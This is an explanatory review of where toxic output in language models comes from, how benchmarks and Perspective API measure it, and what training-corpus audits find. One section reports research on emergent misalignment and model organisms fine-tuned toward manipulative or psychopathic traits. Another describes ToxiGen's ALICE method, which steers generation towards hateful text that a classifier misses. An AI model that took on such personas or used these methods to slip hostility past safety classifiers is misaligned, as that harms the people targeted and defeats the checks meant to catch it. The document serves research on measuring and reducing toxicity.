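# Sources of Toxic Output in Language Models and the Screening of Training Data

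## What toxic output is and how training data can produce it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on enormous collections of human writing, much of it from the web, which include insults, threats, slurs and hatred. A model that learns to predict such text can also write it. Researchers call such text toxic output when a model produces it.

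Language models can produce toxic text even when the prompt is harmless. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took about 77,000 harmless sentence openings from web pages, had five early models complete each one 25 times, and scored the completions with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. OpenAI's GPT-2 produced at least one toxic completion in 25 for 48% of the openings, and the far larger GPT-3 did so for 50%. A single completion is toxic much less often. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) repeated the test on GPT-2 with one completion per opening and found that about 4.2% were toxic. If every opening carried that same risk, 25 attempts would produce at least one toxic completion about 66% of the time. The measured 48% is lower, probably because some openings are much riskier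 than others.

Gehman and colleagues examined 1,225 prompts that had led each of five models to produce at least one continuation with a very high toxicity score. Many of the prompts were themselves toxic. The innocent-looking ones often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a set phrase, such as "full of". This is roughly what one would expect from a program that continues text the way people on the web do.

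### From a corpus to a continuation

A model's corpus is the text it trains on. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive many developers use, held around 250 billion web pages in late 2023. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, puts the corpus for some of them at about 22 trillion tokens, too many for any team of people to read more than a tiny fraction.

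Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The penalty, called cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token.

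Suppose that 97 of every 100 writers in a corpus who begin "I read your review and I think you" continue civilly ("make a good point", "missed the ending") and three continue with "are an idiot". If a model gives the insult a probability p, its average loss on this choice is −0.03 log p − 0.97 log(1 − p). The loss is lowest, at about 0.135, when p is 0.03. A model that gave the insult a probability of 0.001 would have a loss of about 0.208. Pretraining therefore penalises a model for making insults less likely than they are in its corpus. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) makes the general point that, with representative data, enough scale and complete training, the model's probabilities approach those of human-written continuations. Real models only approximate this ideal.

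When the model writes, the software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the prediction again on the longer text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that always picking the most likely token gives dull, repetitive prose, so most systems pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, often after excluding the least likely ones. An insult with a 3% probability will then appear about three times in a hundred, and once it appears, it becomes part of the context for everything after it.

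A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not yet trained further. It continues text fluently and has no particular manner of its own. Developers then put it through later stages of training, together called post-training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as refining the base model for a specific application. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which trains the model on a much smaller dataset to give it a task, a manner or a set of values. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset consists of example answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) observes that this stage adds little raw ability and mostly shapes how the model responds. Reinforcement learning, which usually follows, scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring kind more frequent.

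These later stages can change toxic output a great deal. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on harmless prompts and reported a toxicity rate of 20.3% for the base model and 2.6% for the version Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The paper defines the rate loosely, so the gap matters more than either number. The improvement was much smaller with toxic prompts, on which the fine-tuned version still reached 62.8%. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) likewise found that each of four small instruction-tuned models gave toxic replies to more than 30% of prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups.

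### What counts as toxic

Many studies of toxic output use a definition written for online comment sections. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Researchers use software to make that judgement for a corpus of billions of pages, so in most studies "toxic" means that a named classifier scored the text above a set threshold, often 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

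Several neighbouring terms need keeping apart.

| Term | What it covers | Mild example |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Rude, disrespectful, threatening or hateful language | "Nobody asked you, so keep quiet." |
| Hate speech | Language that attacks people for a protected characteristic, such as religion or ethnicity | "[Group] should not be allowed to live here." |
| Hate speech in polite words | The same attack without slurs or insults | "The vast majority of [group] are poor because they don't value education." |
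| Profanity | Swear words, whether or not they target anyone | "The damn printer has jammed again." |
| Harmful information | Content that helps someone do damage, in any tone | A courteous guide to opening a neighbour's lock |

The polite example comes from Surana and colleagues, who use it to illustrate ToxiGen. *SMARTER* (2025) collects definitions from several datasets. One dataset's term for this category is implicit hate, defined as coded or indirect language that disparages people for who they are.

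Studies draw the boundaries of toxic language differently. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) treats hate speech as one form of toxic language and separates both from mere swearing, whereas *MuTox* (2024), a dataset of toxic speech recordings, counts profanity as toxic but exempts "I hate this movie!" because the hatred is not aimed at people. The annotators in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) agreed that a news report describing violence is not toxic either. International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, according to the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*, whose own working definition is close to the one in the table. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) criticizes researchers for applying the labels "toxic", "hateful", "offensive" and "abusive" to what is effectively the same data.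 Readers can therefore rarely compare percentages from different studies without checking what each study counted.

Polite hostility can be worse than a swear word and still get a lower toxicity score. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026) ran three classifiers over 1,997 documents that discriminated through omission and misattribution. All three rated the documents non-toxic, and one of them, Detoxify, gave a score of 0.005. A fall in measured toxicity is therefore good evidence that rude wording has decreased, but weak evidence that contempt has. It is weaker still as evidence about harmful information, since dangerous instructions can be perfectly civil.

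### Four ways the data could be responsible

Someone who blames the training data for toxic output could be making any of at least four claims, and more than one may be true.

The simplest explanation is that models write more toxic text when it makes up a larger share of their training data. The loss arithmetic above predicts this, and Gehman and colleagues found support for it when they trained GPT-2 further on selected web documents. After training on toxic documents, the chance of at least one toxic completion in 25 rose from 48% to 77% on harmless openings. After training on non-toxic documents, it fell to 23%. Both effects are large, but 23% is still high for a model that has just been trained on non-toxic text. Either the original pretraining still influenced the model or the amount of toxic text is only part of the explanation.

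Perhaps the kind of source is what matters. A banned forum, a news site and a novel might contain equally many rude words and still have different effects. In an open replica of GPT-2's corpus, Gehman and colleagues found that less reliable news sites tended to have a larger share of toxic pages (a rank correlation of −0.35). In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested sources directly by pretraining models with one source left out at a time. Removing books (about 7% of the data) reduced toxic generation by roughly 6%, while removing Wikipedia (about 2%) increased it by roughly 4%. A source's reputation is evidently a poor guide to its effect, since books combine well-edited sentences with strong language and erotic scenes. But books and web pages, whose removal lowered toxic output most, also had the highest concentration of toxic text, so this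 experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the source from that of the amount of toxic text.

Training text may also lead to toxic output through the character it conveys. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that to predict the next post in a forum thread, a model has to simulate the people in it, including their goals, dispositions and writing styles. They call such a simulated character a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines the term more narrowly as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. If this is right, a sneering essay without a single rude word could make toxic output more likely, because the sort of person who writes it also tends to insult people. The causal evidence so far concerns misalignment, a related behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added documents that depict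 AI systems acting against human interests, making up about 1% of the training tokens, and the rate of misaligned answers on one set of test questions rose from 45% to 51%. Documents that depict well-behaved AI systems lowered the rate to 9%. The questions tested how the model would act, not whether it was rude, so it is unclear whether the result carries over to insults.

The remaining claim is that toxic output can originate at the end of training. A base model can continue text in the voice of many personas, and a small fine-tuning set may change which one it adopts. Marks and colleagues propose that each training example strengthens whatever character would plausibly have given the answer it contains. They use this idea to explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning on bad examples, such as insecure code, leads to broadly harmful behaviour. They are unsure how complete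 their account is.

These training sets can be tiny. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) used about 140 items derived from personality questionnaires to push models towards narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters, and the assistant showed traits of those characters even though the stories gave no direct evidence of what the assistant was like. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by contrast, is a case of plain imitation. It fine-tuned a base model on 24,000 prompts and replies from Reddit, choosing replies that were both persuasive and openly toxic, which a classifier could find.

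These claims have different practical implications for developers. If toxic output depends on the amount of toxic text, deleting the documents with the highest toxicity scores should prevent much of it. If it depends on the text's character, the same filter would miss politely expressed contempt. And if 140 examples can change the persona, cleaning trillions of tokens beforehand does not guarantee protection against them.

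### Recognising toxic text and writing it

A language model's ability to recognise toxic text is distinct from its tendency to write it, just as a human moderator can read insults all day without sending any. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes capabilities from propensities in AI systems generally, and cites evidence that the choice of pretraining data greatly affects both.

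Researchers measure a model's ability to recognize toxic text separately from its tendency to write it. To test recognition, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each of their pretrained models on texts that people had labelled, then tested it on texts it had not seen. To test writing, they gave each model prompts and counted the continuations that scored as toxic. Filtering toxic documents out of the pretraining corpus made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at recognizing it. Both effects were largest in the models trained on the most heavily filtered data.

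In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) held the amount of clean web text constant and added increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion. At most, the 4chan posts made up a quarter of the corpus. As their share rose, the base models wrote more toxic text but also got better at detecting it. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations also distinguished toxic from harmless text more accurately. Removing all toxic text from the training data may therefore leave a model less able to recognize it.

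Post-training seems to change mainly a model's tendency to produce toxic output. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits and found them within the first 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model. The same directions could still shift the model's behaviour after post-training, which had changed how the traits were expressed but had not erased them. So a model that answers politely may well still be able to produce toxic output.

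### What each kind of study can show

An audit of a corpus can show what a model trained on. Gehman and colleagues, for example, traced at least 40,000 documents in GPT-2's corpus to links shared on r/The_Donald, a forum to which Reddit had restricted access. But this does not establish that any particular insult from GPT-2 came from those documents, or that GPT-2 would have been civil without them.

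To show that training data causes toxic output, researchers have to change the data, keep everything else the same, and compare the resulting models. This is expensive. Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, which is tiny by current standards. Effects at that size may not hold for models hundreds of times larger, a limitation that applies to nearly every pretraining experiment in the field.

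Psychometric studies, which measure personality with questionnaires, usually yield correlations. *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (2025), for example, links people's descriptions of themselves to their activity on Reddit. Such a correlation could help a developer guess which writers' text to examine, but it does not show whether a model trained on that text would behave like its writers. *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (2025) studies models directly, assigning them personality traits and measuring the change in toxic language. It assigns the traits through the prompt, however, so the experiment shows how instructions affect a trained model and does not test the effect of training text.

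## How toxicity is measured and how far the scores can be trusted

Most toxicity figures for language models come from RealToxicityPrompts or from tests modelled on it. Researchers still use its prompts, which Gehman and colleagues collected in 2020, to test models far newer than the five in the original study. The scores depend on the choice of prompts, the number of continuations and the classifier, which has turned out to be the weakest part of the test.

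### The RealToxicityPrompts test

Gehman and colleagues started from an open replica of GPT-2's corpus, which consists of web pages linked from Reddit. They scored its sentences with Perspective API and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, so that toxic sentences, which are rare on the web, made up half of the sample. They then split each sentence in two, used the first half (about 12 tokens on average) as the prompt, and scored both halves separately with Perspective. In the final set, 21,744 prompts scored as toxic and 77,272 did not.

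Cutting the sentences in half turns many toxic sentences into prompts that look harmless, because the toxicity is usually in only one half (the scores of the two halves have a correlation of −0.08). About 50,000 of the full sentences were toxic, but fewer than 22,000 of the prompts were. At least 27,000 of the harmless-looking prompts, more than a third, must therefore be openings that a human writer finished in a toxic way. Results on these prompts probably overstate how often a model turns toxic after an ordinary sentence from the web.

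For each prompt the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. At each step the software excludes the least likely tokens, keeping just enough of the others to cover 90% of the probability. Perspective then scores each continuation without its prompt. If s(i, j) is the score of continuation j of prompt i, N is the number of prompts and k is the number of continuations (here 25), the two standard metrics are:

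- Expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σᵢ max[s(i, 1), …, s(i, k)]
- Toxicity probability = (1/N) × the number of prompts i for which max[s(i, 1), …, s(i, k)] ≥ 0.5

Expected maximum toxicity is the average score of the most toxic continuation of each prompt, and toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. On harmless prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. On toxic prompts, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.75 and its toxicity probability was 0.88. GPT-3, which has more than a thousand times as many parameters, was within 0.02 of GPT-2 on all four figures.

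Both metrics rise with the number of continuations sampled. Suppose that 2% of a model's continuations are toxic, whatever the prompt. The chance that all 25 continuations of a prompt are clean is 0.98²⁵, or about 0.60, so the toxicity probability is about 40%. With five continuations per prompt, it would be under 10%. An average rate of 2% can't produce more than 40% over 25 continuations, because toxic continuations that cluster on a few risky prompts, as GPT-2's seem to, affect fewer prompts. For GPT-2 writing without a prompt, expected maximum toxicity rose from 0.44 over 25 generated texts to 0.65 over 100.

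HELM, a public benchmark that compares many language models, uses five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, so its toxicity probabilities are not comparable with those of Gehman and colleagues. Its main metric is the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that score as toxic (2% in the example above). This metric is better suited to estimating how often a user would see toxic text, while the two older metrics suit a developer who worries about the worst case.

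### How Perspective arrives at a score

Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, released Perspective in 2017. Besides a toxicity score, Perspective returns scores for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. The classifier learned from human-labelled comments on Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other sites. Conversation AI, the research initiative behind Perspective, said the first version scored text by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. According to the service's documentation, quoted in a discussion on GitHub, the score is the likelihood that a reader would perceive the attribute in the comment. It does not measure severity, so a minor insult that everybody recognises can outscore a veiled threat.

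The service was free and fast, and researchers adopted it widely. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it, of which 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data. Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective was never fit for its central role, partly because of how its training data was labelled. Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions let annotators apply the label if either was true. The classifier therefore learned a broader concept than the published one. The claim that toxicity drives people away is also doubtful, since an experiment cited in the review found that people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

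Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 80 words, and the published documentation does not mention this. The limit hardly matters for a continuation of 20 tokens, but in a web page or a long chatbot answer, an insult after the cutoff has no effect on the score unless the researcher has split the text beforehand.

The probability that a text with a given score is toxic depends on how common toxic text is in the corpus. Gehman and colleagues treated the scores as probabilities because Jigsaw had calibrated them. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw did so on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Real corpora don't have that mix. In such a dataset, a score of 0.9 means that toxic comments get this score nine times as often as harmless ones. If only 2% of a model's continuations are toxic, the odds that one with this score is toxic are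 9 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.18, a probability of about 16%. For a score of 0.5, the usual threshold, the same calculation gives 2%, which is just the overall rate. Real text will not follow this calculation exactly, but it shows why the number of texts scoring above 0.5 is a poor estimate of how many are toxic.

Other errors come from scoring text without its context. Perspective tends to flag slurs that members of a group use among themselves and replies that argue against hatred. It also over-flags some minority dialects. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. They also cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress, in which Perspective's best F1 score (a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) was 0.33 against human judgements of incivility.

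Perspective did better on plainer material than on incivility in Congress, which is not quite what Jigsaw built it to detect. Three of the RealToxicityPrompts authors labelled 100 web documents by hand and agreed with Perspective on 88% of them. On 100 texts written by GPT-2, agreement was 80%, and the correlation with Perspective's scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. These samples are small, but they suggest that Perspective can usually detect open rudeness and is somewhat less reliable on machine-written text, which it has often been used to score. In real-world tests of hate speech detection, it performed very poorly but still beat the classifiers that academic researchers had built.

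Many of these faults affect all models alike, so a comparison between two models is more reliable than either model's absolute score, but only if the same version of the classifier scored both.

### The same text, scored again

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions, and did not announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by running the unchanged text of RealToxicityPrompts through Perspective again in February 2023, over two years after the dataset was published. The number of prompts labeled toxic had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% fall, although its counts give 46%. Around 10,000 prompts lost the toxic label, while 232 gained it. Of the 25,000 full sentences that had originally scored 0.75 or more, only about 5,000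 still did.

HELM had been adding models over time and keeping their old scores, so it was in effect scoring different models with different classifiers. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored continuations of its 37 models, the toxic fraction changed for 13 of them, which produced 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd although its toxic fraction fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, because the models in that part of the table had similar scores. The least toxic models stayed near the top. Readers can probably trust such a ranking to separate the best models from the worst, but not to order models with similar scores.

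Research on methods for reducing toxicity is more vulnerable to changes in the scoring model. One such method, UDDIA, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% in its published results and 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text a few months later. Anyone who had tested a new method in the meantime and compared its score with the published 33.2% would have credited the method with an improvement that came from Jigsaw's changes to the scoring model.

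Rescoring only the continuations, as many papers do, creates a subtler error. The "toxic" group still includes some 10,000 prompts that the newer classifier scores as mild. Mild prompts tend to draw mild continuations, so every model's measured toxicity is too low. When Pozzobon and colleagues relabelled the prompts as well, measured toxicity went back up, especially on the toxic prompts. They recommend that researchers publish the generated text and the scoring date, and rescore old results alongside new ones.

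### Hatred without rude words

Toxicity scores are also less reliable when hateful text is politely worded. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset built around this weakness. It contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them hateful and half harmless, and about 98% of the statements have no slurs or swear words. To produce the dataset, the researchers gathered 20 to 50 example sentences of each kind for each group, showed GPT-3 a selection, and had it write more like them.

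For about 14,000 of the statements they added a method called ALICE, which sets the language model against a toxicity classifier. At each step ALICE rates a candidate word by a weighted sum:

λ₁ × log(probability of the word according to GPT-3) + λ₂ × log(probability of the desired label according to the classifier)

GPT-3's probabilities and the classifier's were each weighted 0.5. To get hatred that the classifier misses, the researchers gave GPT-3 hateful examples and set the desired label to "harmless". The examples make hateful continuations more likely, and the classifier term raises the probability of those that the classifier fails to recognise. Harmless examples combined with the label "toxic" produce innocent sentences that the classifier flags.

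Human annotators judged 94.5% of the toxic examples in ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements, to be hate speech. Perspective or similar classifiers have, for example, mistaken a claim that members of one group had been "bred to be good at sports" for neutral text, and "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong" for toxic text. Hartvigsen and colleagues also found that further training on ToxiGen improved classifiers by 7 to 19% on three sets of human-written hate speech, so the machine-written examples do seem to resemble what people write.

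ToxiGen was built to train and test classifiers, but other researchers now use its prompts to elicit toxic text from language models. They often grade the replies with Perspective, even though the dataset exposed weaknesses in it. Surana and colleagues, for example, tested DExperts on GPT-2. This method raises the probability of words favoured by a second model trained on civil comments, and lowers the probability of words favoured by a third model trained on toxic ones. With DExperts, Perspective rated 0% of continuations as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts and 1.5% on ToxiGen. The 1.5% includes only replies that Perspective flagged, so it could well leave out replies that calmly agreed with a stereotype.

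### When one tool filters and grades

The perfect result on RealToxicityPrompts has another weakness. The two helper models in DExperts were trained on comments from a Jigsaw dataset, and Jigsaw's classifier scored the output, so the test partly measured whether GPT-2 could avoid what Jigsaw's annotators considered toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues describe this circularity as a general feature of the field. Perspective supplied the labels for RealToxicityPrompts and other datasets, developers used it to filter training corpora, and researchers then used it to evaluate the resulting models. An invented example shows how this hides Perspective's errors. Suppose 1,000 outputs of a model include 30 open insults, 20 politely worded hateful remarks that Perspective misses, and 10 harmless jokes that it wrongly flags. Perspective counts 40 toxic outputs, while a careful human would count 50. The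 developer then filters the corpus with Perspective and retrains the model. The insults fall to 9 and the jokes to 3, because the filter removed text like them, but the polite hateful remarks stay at 20. Perspective's count falls from 40 to 12, or by 70%, partly because there are fewer harmless jokes. The actual number of toxic outputs falls from 50 to 29, or by 42%.

The same objection applies to Gehman and colleagues' finding that further training on non-toxic documents made GPT-2 less toxic, since they used Perspective both to select the documents and to score the results. I would be surprised if the whole effect were an artefact, because the classifier is reasonably good at detecting open insults. But the size of the effect is uncertain, and measuring it reliably would require a grader independent of the filter, such as human readers. A second classifier would help less if it was trained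 on the same comments as Perspective.

### The closure of Perspective and what might replace it

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. Jigsaw says that AI capabilities have evolved and that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and it offers no direct help with migration. After that date, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to check an old Perspective score or produce a new one. This will make it impossible to follow the advice to rescore old results, which was the best remedy for silent retraining.

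To preserve what they could of Perspective's scoring, Hartmann and colleagues released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 public datasets, with record identifiers in place of the texts. Researchers can use this archive to study Perspective's errors or to compare a new classifier with it on the same texts, but they cannot use it to score the output of models created after the archive was made.

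Hartmann and colleagues find none of the alternatives to Perspective adequate. By their strict standard, no available classifier is both reproducible and clear about what it measures. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and so inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages, while Perspective covers 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its 13 categories are fixed and the company can change the underlying model at any time, which is how the problems with Perspective began. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take a written policy as part of their input. Researchers can therefore state exactly what should count as toxic, but studies that use different policies measure different things, and few people keep track of prompt versions. A downloaded copy of an open classifier at least cannot change without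 the user's knowledge, and Hartmann and colleagues recommend such models, with clear version numbers, until something better exists.

Hartmann and colleagues criticize Perspective but also warn against treating the amount of criticism it has received as evidence that it was worse than its closed competitors. Jigsaw published documentation, training data and its own bias tests for Perspective, so outsiders could find its faults. The competitors have released nothing comparable.

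Another replacement is a language model used as a judge, which is given a text and a short scoring guide and asked for a number. It can in principle recognise polite contempt, which older classifiers miss. Srikantha, Singh and colleagues (2026) chose this approach in *TriEval*, partly because Perspective can change between versions. They sent 30 hostile requests, such as one for a message telling someone they are worthless, to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Claude Haiku, all from 2023 or 2024. Claude Haiku was also the judge, so it scored its own replies too. Every model refused every request, yet the average toxicity scores ranged from 0.050 for Claude Haiku to 0.085 for Mistral.

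These differences have little to do with toxicity. The program gives 0.05 to any reply that contains a phrase such as "I can't" or the word "harmful", and passes only the rest to the judge. Srikantha and colleagues attribute Mistral's higher score to its longer, more apologetic refusals. The shortcut could also hide real toxicity, because a reply that insulted someone and added that insults are harmful would get 0.05.

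Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people, but that agreement can depend on which people they choose. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's ratings of 1,600 text summaries with those of two human panels. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers, and a judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. People also disagree about what is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues) surveyed 17,280 people. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random online comment toxic, so a judge that matches one group's labels will miss part of what another group objects to.

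### Measurements of open models in 2026

Recent papers still mostly test small open models that are two to four years old. Zhang and colleagues gave seven such models harmless and toxic prompts from a set based on RealToxicityPrompts and scored their outputs with Perspective.

| Model | Released | Type | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom 7B | 2022 | Base | 10.3% | 95.6% |
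| Mistral 7B | 2023 | Base | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2023 | Fine-tuned | 4.7% | 79.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | Not specified | 5.9% | 87.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 2024 | Base | 20.9% | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | Base | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2024 | Fine-tuned | 2.6% | 62.8% |

These percentages are probably the share of prompts with a toxic continuation. The paper describes them as average toxicity scores, but an average score cannot be higher than the average maximum, and for Llama 3.1 8B on toxic prompts the paper reports 98.8% alongside an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84. Mistral 7B shows the same pattern as Llama. The fine-tuned version did far better than the base model but still wrote toxic text in response to most toxic prompts.

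*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* reports a third figure for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 39.5% of its replies to ToxiGen prompts being toxic. The figure for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, also from 2024, was 37.1%. The same Llama model therefore scores 2.6%, 39.5% or 62.8%, depending on the prompts. A model has no single level of toxicity, and a figure reported without its prompts is close to meaningless.

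Later training can also undo some of the improvement. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction-tuned models with versions trained further to solve problems step by step. The models responded to 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored only their final answers. The average toxicity score was 17.7% for the original models, 41.9% after fine-tuning on worked solutions, and 31.4% after reinforcement learning for reasoning.

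When the system prompt forbade toxic content, the three averages were 13.5%, 40.9% and 20.9%. Kini and colleagues conclude that both kinds of reasoning model respond less to such instructions. This is true of the models trained on worked solutions, which hardly reacted, but the other reasoning models' score dropped by a third, compared with about a quarter for the original models. These other reasoning models seem to have become more toxic by default while still responding well to instructions to avoid toxic content.

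### What developers report about their newest models

Toxicity figures are hard to find for the strongest current models. Kini and colleagues reviewed the reports on eight models or groups of models, including Qwen3, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5. Most of the reports covered safety in some form, but none included a toxicity evaluation.

OpenAI does publish scores for hate and harassment, but these measure the share of answers that contain nothing its policies forbid. The scores depend heavily on the difficulty of the test. ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product, scored a perfect 1.000 for hate on OpenAI's standard test. On a harder set, it scored 0.926 for non-violent hate and 0.803 for threatening harassment, compared with 0.840 and 0.672 for the earlier o3. The two tests also use different categories, since the standard "hate" score combines hate with threatening harassment and extremist propaganda.

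OpenAI reported in its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 that the version without extended reasoning scored worse than its predecessor, falling from 0.836 to 0.770 on harassment and from 0.897 to 0.802 on hate. The reasoning version improved from 0.749 to 0.859 on harassment. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models were getting wrong, so a score of 0.770 does not mean that 23% of ordinary conversations contain harassment. Automated graders produced the scores, and OpenAI traced some apparent failures in a related test to the same graders.

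GPT-5.2 is now a year old. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The same caution applies to a perfect score for hate. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, gives harmless responses to harmful requests at a high rate and refuses few harmless ones. The first result describes how the model behaves when someone asks for something harmful, whereas RealToxicityPrompts was designed to measure how often a model becomes abusive when nobody has asked it to.

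## What audits find in the training text

Researchers usually audit a training corpus by drawing a random sample of documents and using software to identify the toxic ones. Published rates for web text range from less than 0.1% to almost 18%, mostly because audits use different software and set it to count different things.

### Searching text that nobody can read

In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) looked for extremist speech in a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open corpus of about 3 trillion tokens. Under their strictest combination of model and definition, 150 documents, or 0.075%, counted as extremist. The sampling error on that count is only about 25 documents either way. But a random sample can easily miss a rare cluster. If 1,000 documents in a corpus of 3 billion came from a single violent forum, a sample of 200,000 would have about a 6% chance of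 including any of them.

Deciding which of the sampled documents are toxic is harder. The fastest method counts words from a list of slurs or obscenities. It misses contempt expressed in polite words and flags text that uses a listed word innocently. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, found that "bitch" came up often in one set of historical newspapers, always referring to a female dog or another animal. A trained classifier such as Perspective takes more of the wording into account and is still fast enough for millions of pages, but it does badly on text unlike its training examples.

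Several newer audits use a language model to judge whether text is toxic. Such a model can in principle tell a page that spreads hatred from one that reports on it, but it is slow. In tests by Arnett and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 took 205 minutes to label 100,000 texts, while Celadon, a small classifier trained on Llama's labels, took five minutes.

A full-text index covers the whole corpus, so auditors can find a rare cluster without relying on luck if they think of a phrase to search for. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) indexed about 1.5 terabytes of the multilingual web corpus FineWeb-2, using the filtered version prepared for a Swiss language model. The index covers German, French, Italian and Swiss German. It lists the documents and positions where each word occurs, so most searches finish in milliseconds.

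Altemir Marinas and colleagues then searched for lists of slurs and insults in each language. On average, each German term matched about 7,800 documents and each French term about 9,200. These counts are probably too low because the search software, Elasticsearch, stops counting at 10,000 matches by default. They are also a poor measure of toxicity. The top results for "halt die Fresse" (roughly "shut your trap") included a translation page, a joke encyclopaedia and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it. In a related English corpus, a search for "vaccines cause autism" returned both pages promoting the claim and pages refuting it.

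An index of the training corpus is more useful for tracing text than for counting it. If a model produces a suspicious passage, a developer can search the corpus for the exact wording.

### The first large counts

Many web corpora start from Common Crawl. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in its archive so that researchers can study it. The crawler also favours sites that many others link to, and English dominates the archive. Common Crawl is therefore not a representative sample of the web, and rates of toxic text measured on it may not hold for the web as a whole.

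When OpenAI collected Reddit links for GPT-2's corpus, it excluded links from sexually explicit and otherwise offensive forums. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to score the corpus's roughly 8 million documents for toxicity and estimated that 4.3% scored 0.5 or more. The share was only 2.1% in the open replica of the corpus, so OpenAI's version was more toxic despite its blocklist. The two corpora cover different periods and share only about 29% of their documents, which may explain the difference. Gehman and colleagues also found that Reddit users had shared at least 3% of the replica's documents on forums that Reddit has banned or restricted, and that these documents were considerably more toxic than the rest.

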